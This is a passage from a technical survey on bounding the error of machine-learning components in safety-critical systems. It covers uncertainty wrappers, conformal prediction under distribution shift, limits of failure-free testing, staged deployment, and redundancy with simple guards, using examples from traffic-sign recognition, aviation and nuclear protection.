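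The error rates in the leaves are not yet trustworthy, because the algorithm chose its questions to give some leaves low error rates on the examples used to build the tree. Engineers therefore run a fresh set of labelled cases, the calibration data, through the finished tree. The calibration data must represent actual use, but the original examples need not. For the pedestrian detector, the researchers built the tree on simulated scenes in which all kinds of weather were equally common, then calibrated it on weather sampled from ten years of German observations.

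Suppose n calibration cases reach a leaf and the component is wrong in k of them. The observed error rate is k/n, but the true rate could be higher. A standard upper bound at confidence level c is the value u that solves

Σ (from i = 0 to k) of C(n, i) · uⁱ · (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 1 − c,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. The left side is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer if the true rate is u. Any rate above u would make the observed result even less likely, so engineers can exclude it at that confidence level. With no errors, the equation becomes (1 − u)ⁿ = 1 − c, and therefore

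u = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n) ≈ −ln(1 − c) / n.

At 95% confidence this is roughly 3/n. The table shows some results.

| Cases in the leaf | Errors | Observed rate | 95% bound | 99.9% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0% | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.10% | 0.23% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.26% | 0.43% |
| 3,000 | 30 | 1% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| 3,000,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.0001% | 0.00023% |

A bound of one in a million therefore requires about three million error-free cases in that leaf alone. A camera taking ten images a second would need 83 hours to collect them, even if every image belonged to the same leaf and provided new information. Finer trees make the problem worse because they spread the same data over more leaves.

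The confidence level also applies to each leaf separately. A tree with a depth of eight can have 256 leaves, and with 95% bounds, up to 13 of them could be expected to have a true error rate above their bound. Published wrappers therefore use confidence levels between 99% and 99.99%.

### Adding the chance of being out of scope

The bound q from a leaf applies only within the intended scope. Let s be the probability that the current input lies outside it. Nobody can collect a representative sample of everything outside the scope, so *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* makes the worst-case assumption that outputs there are never correct. An output is then correct only if the input is in scope and the component gets it right, so the combined bound is

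u = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − q) = s + q − sq.

With q = 0.2% and s = 1%, u is about 1.2%, nearly all of it from the doubt about scope.

Kläs and Jöckel, in *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, show the effect with a recogniser that reports a 50 km/h speed limit in three situations. At the requested confidence level of 99.99%, the wrapper bounds the probability of error at 0.2% in dry weather in Mannheim and at 1.7% in the same place with 7 mm of rain an hour. In New York the bound is 100%, because the engineers built the recogniser for German roads. At this confidence level, even a leaf with no errors needs about 4,600 cases to give a bound of 0.2%.

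GPS coordinates can show whether a component is being used in its intended country, but many other changes in scope have no such simple test. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* describes a way to estimate s from the images themselves. Researchers added blur and fog to traffic-sign images and measured the statistical distance between batches of 50 images and the training data. They then fitted a curve relating this distance to the network's error rate. The curve gave values of s between 0 and 0.11 for ten batches of German traffic signs, and between 0.88 and 1 for ten batches of house numbers. The contrast was weaker with a person detector, which had values of 0.01 to 0.15 for familiar images and 0.43 to 0.47 for street scenes from another dataset.

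This method needs the activations of the network's second-to-last layer, so strict black-box access is not enough. It also rates batches of images rather than single images, and it gives an estimate without an upper confidence limit. If engineers use this estimate as s in the formula, the combined figure is no longer a guaranteed bound, even if they calibrated the leaves carefully.

### From single images to sequences

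A car usually sees the same sign in many images as it approaches. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023), Groß, Kläs and colleagues studied how to bound the error when the system classifies the sign by majority vote across these images. They used 1,307 series of about 30 photographs each from a German benchmark, split into 522 for training, 392 for calibration and 392 for testing. To imitate real conditions, they added nine defects, including rain, haze, backlight, dirt and a steamed-up lens, in combinations drawn from historical weather and street data. They made 28 versions of each calibration and test series and took ten consecutive images from each version.

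The network alone misclassified 7.89% of these images. The majority vote cut the error rate to 5.57% on average and to 3.69% by the tenth image. A bound for one image doesn't apply to the vote, so the researchers compared several ways to bound the vote's error. The simplest uses the estimate for the current image. Others take the lowest estimate so far, the highest, or the product of all of them. With three images at 5% each, the product is 0.0125%, which would be right only if the errors were independent. The new wrapper uses a second decision tree with four extra features: the share of images whose predicted label matches the vote, the number of images so far, the number of different labels predicted for them, and the total certainty of the predictions that match the vote.

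The researchers scored the methods with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability of error and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 otherwise). Lower scores are better. They also measured overconfidence, the part of the score that comes from estimates below the observed error rate.

| Method | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Single images, original wrapper | 0.0661 | 0.000007 |
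| Vote, estimate for the current image | 0.0498 | 0.000039 |
| Vote, product of estimates | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Vote, lowest estimate | 0.0481 | 0.00018 |
| Vote, highest estimate | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Vote, new wrapper | 0.0356 | 0.0 |

Always stating the vote's average error rate of 5.57%, regardless of the images, would score 0.0526. The new wrapper's score is about a third better. Taking the highest estimate is safe but scores worse than the constant rate. Multiplying the estimates produces high overconfidence, which confirms that errors in successive images tend to share causes. Two of the four new features, the share of agreeing images and their total certainty, were enough to reach the best score.

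The new wrapper gave its lowest upper bound on the error probability, 0.72% at 99.9% confidence, for 65.9% of cases. The original wrapper's lowest bound was more than twice as high and covered about half as many cases.

The 99.9% figure is somewhat doubtful because the binomial formula treats calibration cases as independent, while the roughly 110,000 calibration images came from only 392 photographed series. If each series counted as one case, the bound would be about 1.7% even with no errors in all 392. The number of independent cases is probably between 392 and 110,000, since the 28 versions of a series show the same photographs in different weather. The test showed no overconfidence, which is reassuring, but its images came from the same benchmark and had the same simulated defects.

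*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* has a more extreme version of this problem. The researchers calibrated wrappers for small networks that identify blood-cell types, using nearly 2.3 million cells from just 33 donors. That many cells can give a very tight bound for people like those donors, but 33 people is a small sample for judging how much the next patient may differ. The study does show that wrappers work on data other than images. One of the more useful features compares a cell's label with the labels of similar cells in the same blood sample, which the network does not use when it classifies a single cell.

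### Conformal prediction

For a component that estimates a number, such as the distance to an obstacle, a range can be more useful than a probability of error. Conformal prediction produces such ranges. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe the common version, which keeps the calibration data separate from the training data:

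1. Run the trained component on n calibration cases and record the size of each error.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Choose the acceptable probability α of missing the true value.
4. Take the error at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, and call it q.
5. For each new output, report the range from the output minus q to the output plus q.

Suppose nine calibration errors, in metres, are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.1, 1.4 and 2.0. For 80% coverage, q is the error at position 0.8 × 10 = 8, which is 1.4 m. If the component then estimates a distance of 30 m, the range is 28.6 to 31.4 m. A braking check could use the lower end as its distance. For 90% coverage, q is the largest error, 2.0 m. For 95%, the position rounds up to 10, but there are only nine errors, so the range is infinite.

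The guarantee follows from a simple argument about ranks. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. The chance that it lands in one of the first eight is therefore at least 80%. In general, if Y is the true value and R(X) the range for input X, then

P(Y is in R(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

The argument requires only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. It does not matter how the component works or how its errors are distributed. The range is still valid for a poor component, but it is wide.

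For classification, the range becomes a set of labels. Engineers can define the error as one minus the score the network gave the correct label. If the calibration procedure yields q = 0.8, the set for a new image contains every label with a score of at least 0.2. For a blurred sign, the set might contain the speed limits 50, 60 and 80. The scores do not have to be real probabilities, because the calibration step uses them only to rank cases.

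### Comparing the two guarantees

An uncertainty wrapper bounds the probability that a particular label is wrong, while conformal prediction produces a set of labels that is likely to include the right one. *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compared the two with each other and with estimates from inside the model. The wrapper gave the most reliable estimates for single labels, which conformal prediction was not designed to provide. For sets of labels, a combination of both methods adapted best to the situation and kept coverage most uniform across different kinds of input. All four researchers work at Fraunhofer IESE, the institute that developed the wrapper, so an independent comparison would be useful.

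The guarantees also differ in how they account for luck in the calibration data. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a guarantee that holds on average over all calibration sets from a "two-level" guarantee, which gives both a coverage level for future cases and the confidence that the calibration set in hand achieves it. Standard conformal prediction gives only the average guarantee. The wrapper's bound is two-level, with an error rate for the leaf and a confidence level for that rate.

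The difference is large in small samples. In the example with nine errors, coverage is at least 80% on average over possible calibration sets. But if the errors are continuous, about 44% of those sets would give a range that covers fewer than 80% of future cases, and about 7% would give one that covers fewer than 60%. An engineer has only one calibration set and cannot tell whether its range covers too few cases. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) addresses this weakness in models that approximate computationally intensive engineering calculations.

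Conformal prediction can also provide two levels if engineers take a larger error from the sorted list than the standard rule requires. The largest of the nine errors, 2.0 m, gives a range that covers less than 80% of future cases only if all nine calibration errors fell in the lower 80% of the distribution, which has a probability of 0.8⁹, or 13%. Engineers can therefore be 87% confident of at least 80% coverage, by the same arithmetic as for a leaf without errors. With 3,000 calibration cases, the largest error gives 95% confidence of at least 99.9% coverage.

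### On average, but not in each case

Neither method guarantees anything about one particular input. Barber and colleagues illustrate this with a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. Ranges that are right for 95% of patients on average could still be wrong for every patient under 25, provided they are right for more than 95% of older patients.

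A guarantee for each individual would be better, but a useful one is impossible without further assumptions. Barber and colleagues restate a known proof that any method with such a guarantee for every possible distribution of data must produce ranges of infinite average length at almost every input value that does not recur. For example, if doctors record age, weight and blood pressure precisely enough, no calibration patient matches the new one exactly. The data then cannot rule out that patients with the new patient's values respond very differently from patients with similar values, so a method whose guarantee must hold for every distribution has to allow for any response.

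Barber and colleagues also tried a weaker requirement of 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. Ranges with 99.5% coverage overall meet this requirement. They miss 0.5% of patients, and even if all the misses fall in one group of 10%, the miss rate in that group is 0.5% / 10% = 5%. In general, a miss rate of αδ overall ensures a miss rate of at most α in every group of share δ or more. Such ranges can be very wide, but Barber and colleagues prove that no method can give substantially narrower ranges if it has to meet the requirement for every possible group.

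Engineers can get useful guarantees if they restrict the groups in advance, for instance to patients who are similar by some measure. Later work, including *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025), studies other guarantees that fall between the average over all cases and the individual case. A wrapper's leaves are also groups fixed in advance. Each leaf contains many cases, so the impossibility result does not apply to its bound, but the bound still covers only the average error over the leaf. If the leaf "dry weather, daylight, near" includes a few badly faded signs, they get the same low bound as the clean ones, unless engineers add fading as a feature and find enough faded signs to calibrate another leaf.

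Averages over leaves can also make the estimate jump abruptly. In the pedestrian example that motivates *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, moving a person from 11.450 to 11.451 m away raised the estimate from 16% to 43%, because the tree splits at that distance. The study tested five smoother replacements for the tree. The best, an average over many trees, improved the Brier score slightly, from 0.122 to 0.119, but its overconfidence was 0.059, compared with less than one in a million for the single tree. The single tree is the better choice for a safeguard, despite its jumps, because a bound that is too low can lead the system to accept a dangerous output.

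### When the data change

Both guarantees hold only if future cases resemble the calibration data. Suppose a conformal range covers 97% of cases in dry weather and 77% in rain. If 10% of the calibration cases are rainy, overall coverage is 95%. In a season when half of all driving is in rain, overall coverage falls to 87%, even though the component and its coverage in each condition are unchanged. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) addresses such changes in the mix of known conditions.

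A wrapper with separate leaves for dry and rainy weather copes better with such a change. More rain sends more inputs to the rainy leaf, but its bound stays valid. The bound fails when the cases within a leaf change, such as when a town installs a new type of sign. The wrapper has no feature for the new design, so it keeps attaching the old bound.

Researchers have developed many ways to relax the requirement, but each introduces another assumption. One approach gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new conditions. This works if the frequency of inputs changes while the relation between input and correct answer stays the same, and if engineers can estimate how much each input's frequency has changed. A variant covers cases where some types of sign become more common but each type looks the same as before. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*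 (2026) reviews both methods. Other methods adjust the range continually as true answers arrive, so they suit sales forecasts better than a sign recogniser that never receives the true answers.

Some recent methods use unlabelled data from the new conditions, which are much easier to collect than labelled data. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses such data to estimate how much coverage has fallen and to reduce the loss. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) have the classifier label the new data itself, and they derive a lower bound on coverage. They assume a limit on how much the appearance of each class has changed, and the bound weakens as the classifier's error on the original data grows. In their image experiments, the method recovered some of the lost coverage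 but produced larger sets.

*Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and Chen, 2025) presents a way to train a model so that changes in the data affect coverage less. Across six datasets, the method reduced the gap between target and actual coverage to as little as 3.2 percentage points, and its prediction sets were 37% smaller on average than those of a worst-case method. That is a good result for many purposes, but a gap of 3.2 points is 32 times a permitted error rate of 0.1%.

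The worst-case methods keep a firm guarantee by assuming a limit on the change. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, describe the limit with two numbers. A share ρ of cases may change arbitrarily, and the errors on all other cases may grow by up to ε. Apart from a correction for sample size, the new range then uses

q = (the error that a share 1 − α + ρ of calibration cases do not exceed) + ε.

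For 90% coverage with ρ = 5% and ε = 0.3 m, engineers would add 0.3 m to the error that 95% of calibration cases stay within. Without this correction, if 86% of calibration errors are at least 0.3 m below the old q, coverage could fall to 86% − 5% = 81%. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses the correction to plan safe movements in surroundings that differ from those in the calibration data, and Long and colleagues extend it to a two-level guarantee.

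Engineers have to supply ρ and ε themselves. Long and colleagues state that the method needs a known limit on the difference between the old and new data, and engineers cannot tell from the calibration data what future data will be like. The formula also fails when ρ reaches α, because the arbitrary cases alone can then account for all the permitted errors. For an error rate of one in a million, engineers would have to know that fewer than one future case in a million will be of a kind they did not foresee.

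## What failure-free testing and redundancy can show

Bounding the error of a single output at one in a million takes about three million error-free cases, and requirements for whole systems can be stricter still, such as the airliner limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this limit is not excessive, because a system that just meets it still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. It is difficult to show that a system meets the limit when the only evidence is that it has run for some time without failing.

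### Testing as the only evidence

Suppose a system fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for t₀ hours without failing is e^(−λt₀), so a long failure-free run makes high rates unlikely. If an observer begins by treating every rate as equally plausible, averaging over the rates after the test gives

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and a 9% chance of running another 10,000. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion failure-free hours of testing. Bloomfield and Rushby put this at around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

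To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below a given limit, a system must run without failure for about three times the average time between failures at that limit, by the same arithmetic as for a leaf without errors. Strigini (2021) cites a calculation by the research organisation RAND that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more than about one death per 100 million miles, roughly the rate on American roads today. A fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death during the test would raise the distance to about 435 million miles.

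Developers usually fix faults as they find them, but extrapolating from the improvement can still predict an impractically long wait for the last faults to appear. Butler and Finelli (1993) tried this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, using data from an experimental program whose chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% over the first six fixes. By the fitted trend, developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, and the last fault would take about 340,000 years to appear. Frequent faults appear early, which leaves the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

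Testing can demonstrate much lower failure rates when a system acts rarely and engineers can test it quickly. By Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, a system that handles one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing for the same requirement if each test took a tenth of a second. This could suit an AI component that approves one maintenance plan a day, provided someone can check each answer just as quickly. The test cases must also be a random sample of what the system will meet in use, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider very demanding even for a target of one failure in a thousand.

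### Adding prior confidence

Aircraft makers get around these limits because they know the design in detail, which gives them good reason to believe the software contains no critical faults. Software without such faults never fails critically, however long it runs, so testing only has to address the remaining doubt about whether there are any.

Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to combine the two kinds of evidence. Suppose engineers are 95% confident that a system has no faults. Otherwise it fails at some unknown rate λ. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of a failure in the next t hours is

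0.05 × (e^(−λt₀) − e^(−λ(t₀ + t))) / (0.95 + 0.05 × e^(−λt₀)).

The numerator is the probability that the system is faulty, survives the test and then fails. The denominator is the probability that it survives the test, faulty or not. Nobody knows the failure rate λ, so the method uses the value that gives the worst result. A high rate would probably have caused a failure during the test, and a very low rate would cause few failures afterwards, so the worst value lies in between. The table compares the resulting chances of failure-free operation with those from testing alone.

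| Length of the next period | Testing alone | Testing with 95% prior confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the test | 50% | at least 98.7% |
| 10 times the test | 9% | at least 96.4% |
| 100 times the test | 1% | at least 95.3% |

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers who have seen n hours of operation without a failure can expect another 10n hours without one. Most of the benefit comes from the prior confidence, which alone would give at least a 95% probability of no failure over any period.

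Errors in the prior can therefore have a large effect. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) considers a system whose analysis gives a one in ten million chance of an accident per mission. If there is a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong and the true figure is one in a hundred, the overall probability is about one in a thousand, or 10,000 times the original claim. If engineers can defend a weaker backup claim of one in ten thousand even when the main analysis is wrong, the overall figure falls to about one in 100,000. Such doubts are realistic. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where assessments made before operation were badly wrong.

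Engineers usually cannot claim any confidence that a learned component is free of faults, because they already know it makes errors. Prior confidence has to come from another part of the system. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) proposes getting it from a conventionally verified safety subsystem. Road testing can then provide enough additional confidence if the requirements are not too extreme.

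### Staged deployment

When a system enters service, engineers need enough confidence for its first period of operation, not its whole service life. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a type of system will eventually run for a billion hours, but the few copies in service in the first year will run for a total of only 100,000. Given the factor of ten, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing are enough for that year. If the year passes without a failure, its 100,000 hours support a larger fleet in the next year, and so on. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) develops this into a method for deciding how fast to expand while keeping the risk acceptable.

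Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, objects in *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022) that such schemes expose other road users to undue risk. He argues that a period without accidents does not show that it is safe to continue, and that releasing cars in phases does not solve the problem. Koopman would build up the safety case, the documented argument that the car is safe, rather than the mileage.

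Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Koopman's criticism applies to schemes based only on testing and experience, and that Koopman accepts staged deployment when it starts from justified prior confidence. But in the talk, Koopman also rejects "probably perfect" arguments, which start from confidence that the system has no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that early users face a higher estimated risk than later ones, but consider this ethical as long as the initial risk is tolerable and experience then reduces the estimate.

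Their defence depends on the prior. Without that prior, there is still a 91% chance of at least one failure in the next 100,000 hours after 10,000 failure-free hours, so a staged release of a pure black box would be an experiment on the public. The defence is much stronger when a verified guard surrounds the AI component, but only for the hazards that the guard covers.

The figures also assume that future conditions resemble past ones. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much earlier experience is worth when a vehicle moves to a new setting. In its example, engineers start with 80% confidence that the vehicle is safe enough. They also have reason to think the new setting is easier, because adverse scenarios make up 9% of the total there, compared with 14% in the old one. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting, their confidence rises to 84.4%.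 Adding 1,000 from the old setting raises it to about 89.9%, and further old evidence makes almost no difference.

Operational records must also be detailed enough to show which failures were dangerous. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, use the example of a car's safety monitor. If it made 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two missed dangers, a log that recorded only "four failures" would not show how many were dangerous. Salako and Muhammad find that even cautious use of such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. Telling the failures apart is also difficult. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, analysts have to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise, and the result depends on a model of the traffic.

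A failure in service ends the failure-free record that the argument depends on. In aviation, investigators examine every incident, and regulators can require repairs or ground a fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which repairing faults as they appear makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect and the aircraft keep flying in the meantime.

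### Do several models multiply reliability?

The failure rates of two redundant models can be multiplied only if the models fail independently. In that case, if each model fails on one input in 10,000 and the system fails only when both do, the system fails on one input in 100 million. Redundancy could then offer a way around the testing limit, because testing each model to one in 10,000 is feasible, whereas testing the pair to one in 100 million usually is not.

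Assuming that errors are independent can greatly change the estimated chance of failure. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that vote once a second, each with a one in a million chance of error per vote. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two err on the same vote during an hour is about one in 100 million. Without independence, it could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred.

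Programs written by separate teams can fail together even if the teams never communicate, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Let θ_A and θ_B be the probabilities that versions A and B fail on a particular input. These vary from input to input, and the probability that both versions fail on a random input is

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if both versions tend to find the same inputs hard. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and both versions then fail together less often than the product of their failure rates. The table shows the effect for two models that each fail on one input in 10,000 overall and whose failures are independent on any given input.

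| Where the failures occur | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| Evenly across all inputs | 1 in 100 million |
| Each fails on 1% of the hard inputs, which are 1% of the total | 1 in 1 million |
| Each fails on half of the hard inputs, which are 0.02% of the total | 1 in 20,000 |
| Both fail on all of the hard inputs, which are 0.01% of the total | 1 in 10,000 |

In the last case, the second model adds nothing. Tests of each model separately would give the same failure rate in all four cases.

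Butler and Finelli describe Knight and Leveson's experiment, the best known on whether different versions of a program fail independently. Programmers wrote 27 versions of one program, and the experimenters ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average. If they had failed independently at that rate, two or more would have been expected to fail together on at most about 170 inputs. They failed together on far more, and the experimenters rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Other researchers later confirmed the result.

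Diversity is still useful. Littlewood and Rushby note in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012) that the same experiment showed considerable benefits on average, and that Airbus flight controls with diverse software have accumulated huge numbers of flight hours with apparently no critical failure of the diverse parts. But we can't derive a figure for a particular system from an average benefit across many.

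Engineers cannot determine by testing whether versions fail independently, because shared failures are too rare to show up in tests. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely reveal no shared failure. Engineers who then assumed independence would calculate a failure rate of about three in 100 million hours, which is over 300 times too low.

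The argument about hard inputs also applies to learned models. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that groups of perception models are generally more reliable than their individual members, but they see no feasible way to validate that the members fail independently and no strong reason to believe it. They cite an accident in San Francisco in which a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw the victim under a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged the victim for several yards. They doubt that any test set would have included such a scene. A different set of images used to train a second model would probably have lacked it too. Bloomfield and Rushby also think that new rare situations will keep appearing however many developers collect, so a larger training set might not remove the shared failures.

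### A complex channel and a simple one

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplication is valid. Littlewood had worked on the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. It was required to fail on no more than one in a thousand demands, which are occasions when the reactor needs to shut down. The other system is hard-wired and much simpler, and might have no design faults.

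Let A be the complex channel and B the simple one. Littlewood and Rushby call B perfect if it will never fail critically, however long it operates. They use p_A for the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p_B for the probability that B is imperfect. The system fails only if both channels fail, which cannot happen if B is perfect. To be cautious, the proof assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Then

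P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B.

This multiplication remains valid even when some demands are harder than others. If A fails, the demand was probably hard, which would make B more likely to fail too if B had faults. The proof already allows for this by assuming that B, if it has faults, fails whenever A does. Whether B has faults is a fixed fact about its design, so it does not depend on the current demand.

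The people who estimate p_A and p_B may still have linked doubts. If A fails in testing, for example, they may suspect that its developers misunderstood the safety requirements, and B's developers may have made the same mistake. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C that a common cause defeats both channels:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B.

They suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, in line with a limit recommended in the British nuclear industry. If p_A is one in 1,000 and p_B is one in 100, the total is about one failure in 50,000 demands. Improving both channels to one in 10,000 would make the product one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000 because of C.

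A fuel emergency on an Airbus A340 in 2005 shows how a common cause can defeat a monitor. Two engines stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers control the pumps, and the aircraft uses the one that a test rates as healthier. That computer generated the right commands, but a fault kept it from sending them. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system ignored its alarms unless both computers had failed. The designers' flawed health test had disabled both the fuel control and the alarm.

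The theorem gives engineers a reason to choose a simple guard over a second AI model. Suppose an AI component fails on one demand in 10,000, and engineers add another model with the same failure rate. Without evidence about shared failures, they can claim only one in 10,000 for the pair. To show one in 100 million with 95% confidence, they would need about 300 million representative demands without a joint failure. If they add a simple guard instead and are 99% confident that it is perfect, multiplying the AI's failure rate by their 1% doubt gives one in a million, and with the suggested value of C the bound is about one in 90,000. That is a ninefold improvement on the AI alone. It is far smaller than the improvement they would get by simply multiplying two models' failure rates, but they can defend it without measuring how often the AI and the guard would fail together.

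A guard also adds a source of false alarms. When either channel can trigger the safe action, the system misses a danger only if both fail, but one mistaken channel can cause an unnecessary shutdown or emergency stop. Littlewood and Rushby therefore count these interventions separately in the total risk, with their own frequency and consequences. Engineers must also argue that the guard will not act unnecessarily.

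The "possibly perfect" argument applies to the whole guard, including its sensors and the processing of their data. It can cover an assured guard, but not one with learned perception and a known error rate. For the latter, engineers need the formula with the covariance. A second learned model can still serve as a layer in front of an assured guard. If the guard's interventions are frequent enough to count, engineers can measure directly how many the extra layer makes unnecessary.

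## Models that predict whether requirements will hold

Engineers usually have to choose a safeguard before they have a finished system to test. *Evaluating Architectural Safeguards for Uncertain AI Black-Box Components* (Scheerer, 2023), a dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, shows how they can compare candidate safeguards by calculation, using a model of the software and its surroundings.

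### Replacing the component with its error rates

A conventional reliability model lists a system's parts, how they depend on each other and how likely each is to fail. An AI component is hard to include because its chance of error varies with the input and nobody can work out that chance from the component's internals. Scheerer represents the component with a sensitivity model, a table of its probability of error under each combination of observable conditions, such as brightness and sensor noise. Engineers can fill in the table by altering inputs and recording how the outputs change, or by asking an expert to estimate the values.

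Like the leaves of an uncertainty wrapper, the table treats all inputs under the same conditions alike, but it contains estimates rather than upper bounds. Scheerer explicitly assumes that once engineers know the conditions, they can learn nothing more from the image about whether the component is wrong. Engineers can make this assumption more realistic by adding stronger indicators, such as whether an input lies in a region where someone has verified the component's answers, but these can take too long to compute while driving.

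An existing reliability tool then combines the component's error rate in each condition c with the failure rates of the hardware, the network and the other software. The overall prediction weights the results by how often each condition occurs:

P(system works) = Σ P(c) × P(system works in condition c).

The calculation assumes that hardware failures are independent of the conditions. Heavy rain that blurs the camera image and also gets into the electronics would break this assumption.

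### Comparing designs for a steering system

Scheerer tried the method on two neural networks, Chauffeur and Rambo, from a public competition to predict a car's steering angle from camera images. The sensitivity models came from 5,614 test images, which a program randomly blurred, brightened or darkened. A third design ran both networks and combined their answers, as in N-version programming. Scheerer assumed a frequency for each condition and took a generic design for the rest of the car's software from the literature.

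| Image condition | Assumed share | Chauffeur | Rambo | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, normal brightness | 28% | 94.48% | 94.56% | 95.96% |
| Sharp, dark | 21% | 93.30% | 94.11% | 95.62% |
| Sharp, bright | 21% | 93.05% | 94.34% | 95.43% |
| Blurred, normal brightness | 12% | 93.47% | 93.65% | 95.42% |
| Blurred, dark | 9% | 93.74% | 94.62% | 95.61% |
| Blurred, bright | 9% | 92.48% | 94.35% | 95.23% |
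| **Weighted average** | | 93.56% | 94.29% | 95.61% |
| **Whole system** | | 91.70% | 92.42% | 93.72% |

The whole system does worse than the steering component because other parts can fail too. Even with a perfect steering network, it would reach only 97.98%. Scheerer also modelled a filter that removes all blur before the image reaches the network. The filter raised the prediction for the whole system from 91.70% to 91.83% with Chauffeur and from 92.42% to 92.49% with Rambo, which is far less than combining the networks does.

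Because a steering angle is rarely exactly right, Scheerer converted each network's typical error e into a success probability of 1 − e / (20 × ē), where ē is the average error of the three designs. For Chauffeur in normal conditions, this is 1 − 0.0577 / (20 × 0.0522), or about 94.5%. With a factor of 10 in place of 20, the same network would score 89%, though the ranking of the designs would stay the same. The percentages in the table are therefore not the share of steering decisions that were correct.

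Errors in the assumed shares would also not change the ranking of the three designs, because Rambo beats Chauffeur in every row and the combination beats both. The case for the filter is weaker because it depends on those shares. Rambo scores 0.91 points higher on sharp images than on blurred ones in normal brightness, but 0.51 points lower in the dark. If dark images were twice as common as normally lit ones, the same calculation would predict that the filter makes the system less reliable. The odd result for dark images may come from the way the program altered them, but an engineer who had only the overall averages would not notice the problem.

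Conditions missing from the table are a more serious source of error. Scheerer concedes that brightness and blur are poor indicators for real driving, and reweighting the rows cannot show the effect of fog or a snow-covered road. The validation does not address this problem because it mainly checked that a more accurate network leads to higher predicted reliability. The formula makes that outcome almost inevitable, so the check tests the implementation rather than how well the predictions match real cars.

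### Which requirements a model can settle

An earlier conference paper, *Towards classes of architectural dependability assurance for machine-learning-based systems* (2020), proposed sorting systems by the assurances that engineers can give about them. Scheerer's dissertation develops four classes. The class depends on the requirement as well as the system:

- **Static:** engineers can predict before deployment whether the system meets the requirement.
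- **Monitor:** they can do so for most situations, but need runtime monitors for the rest.
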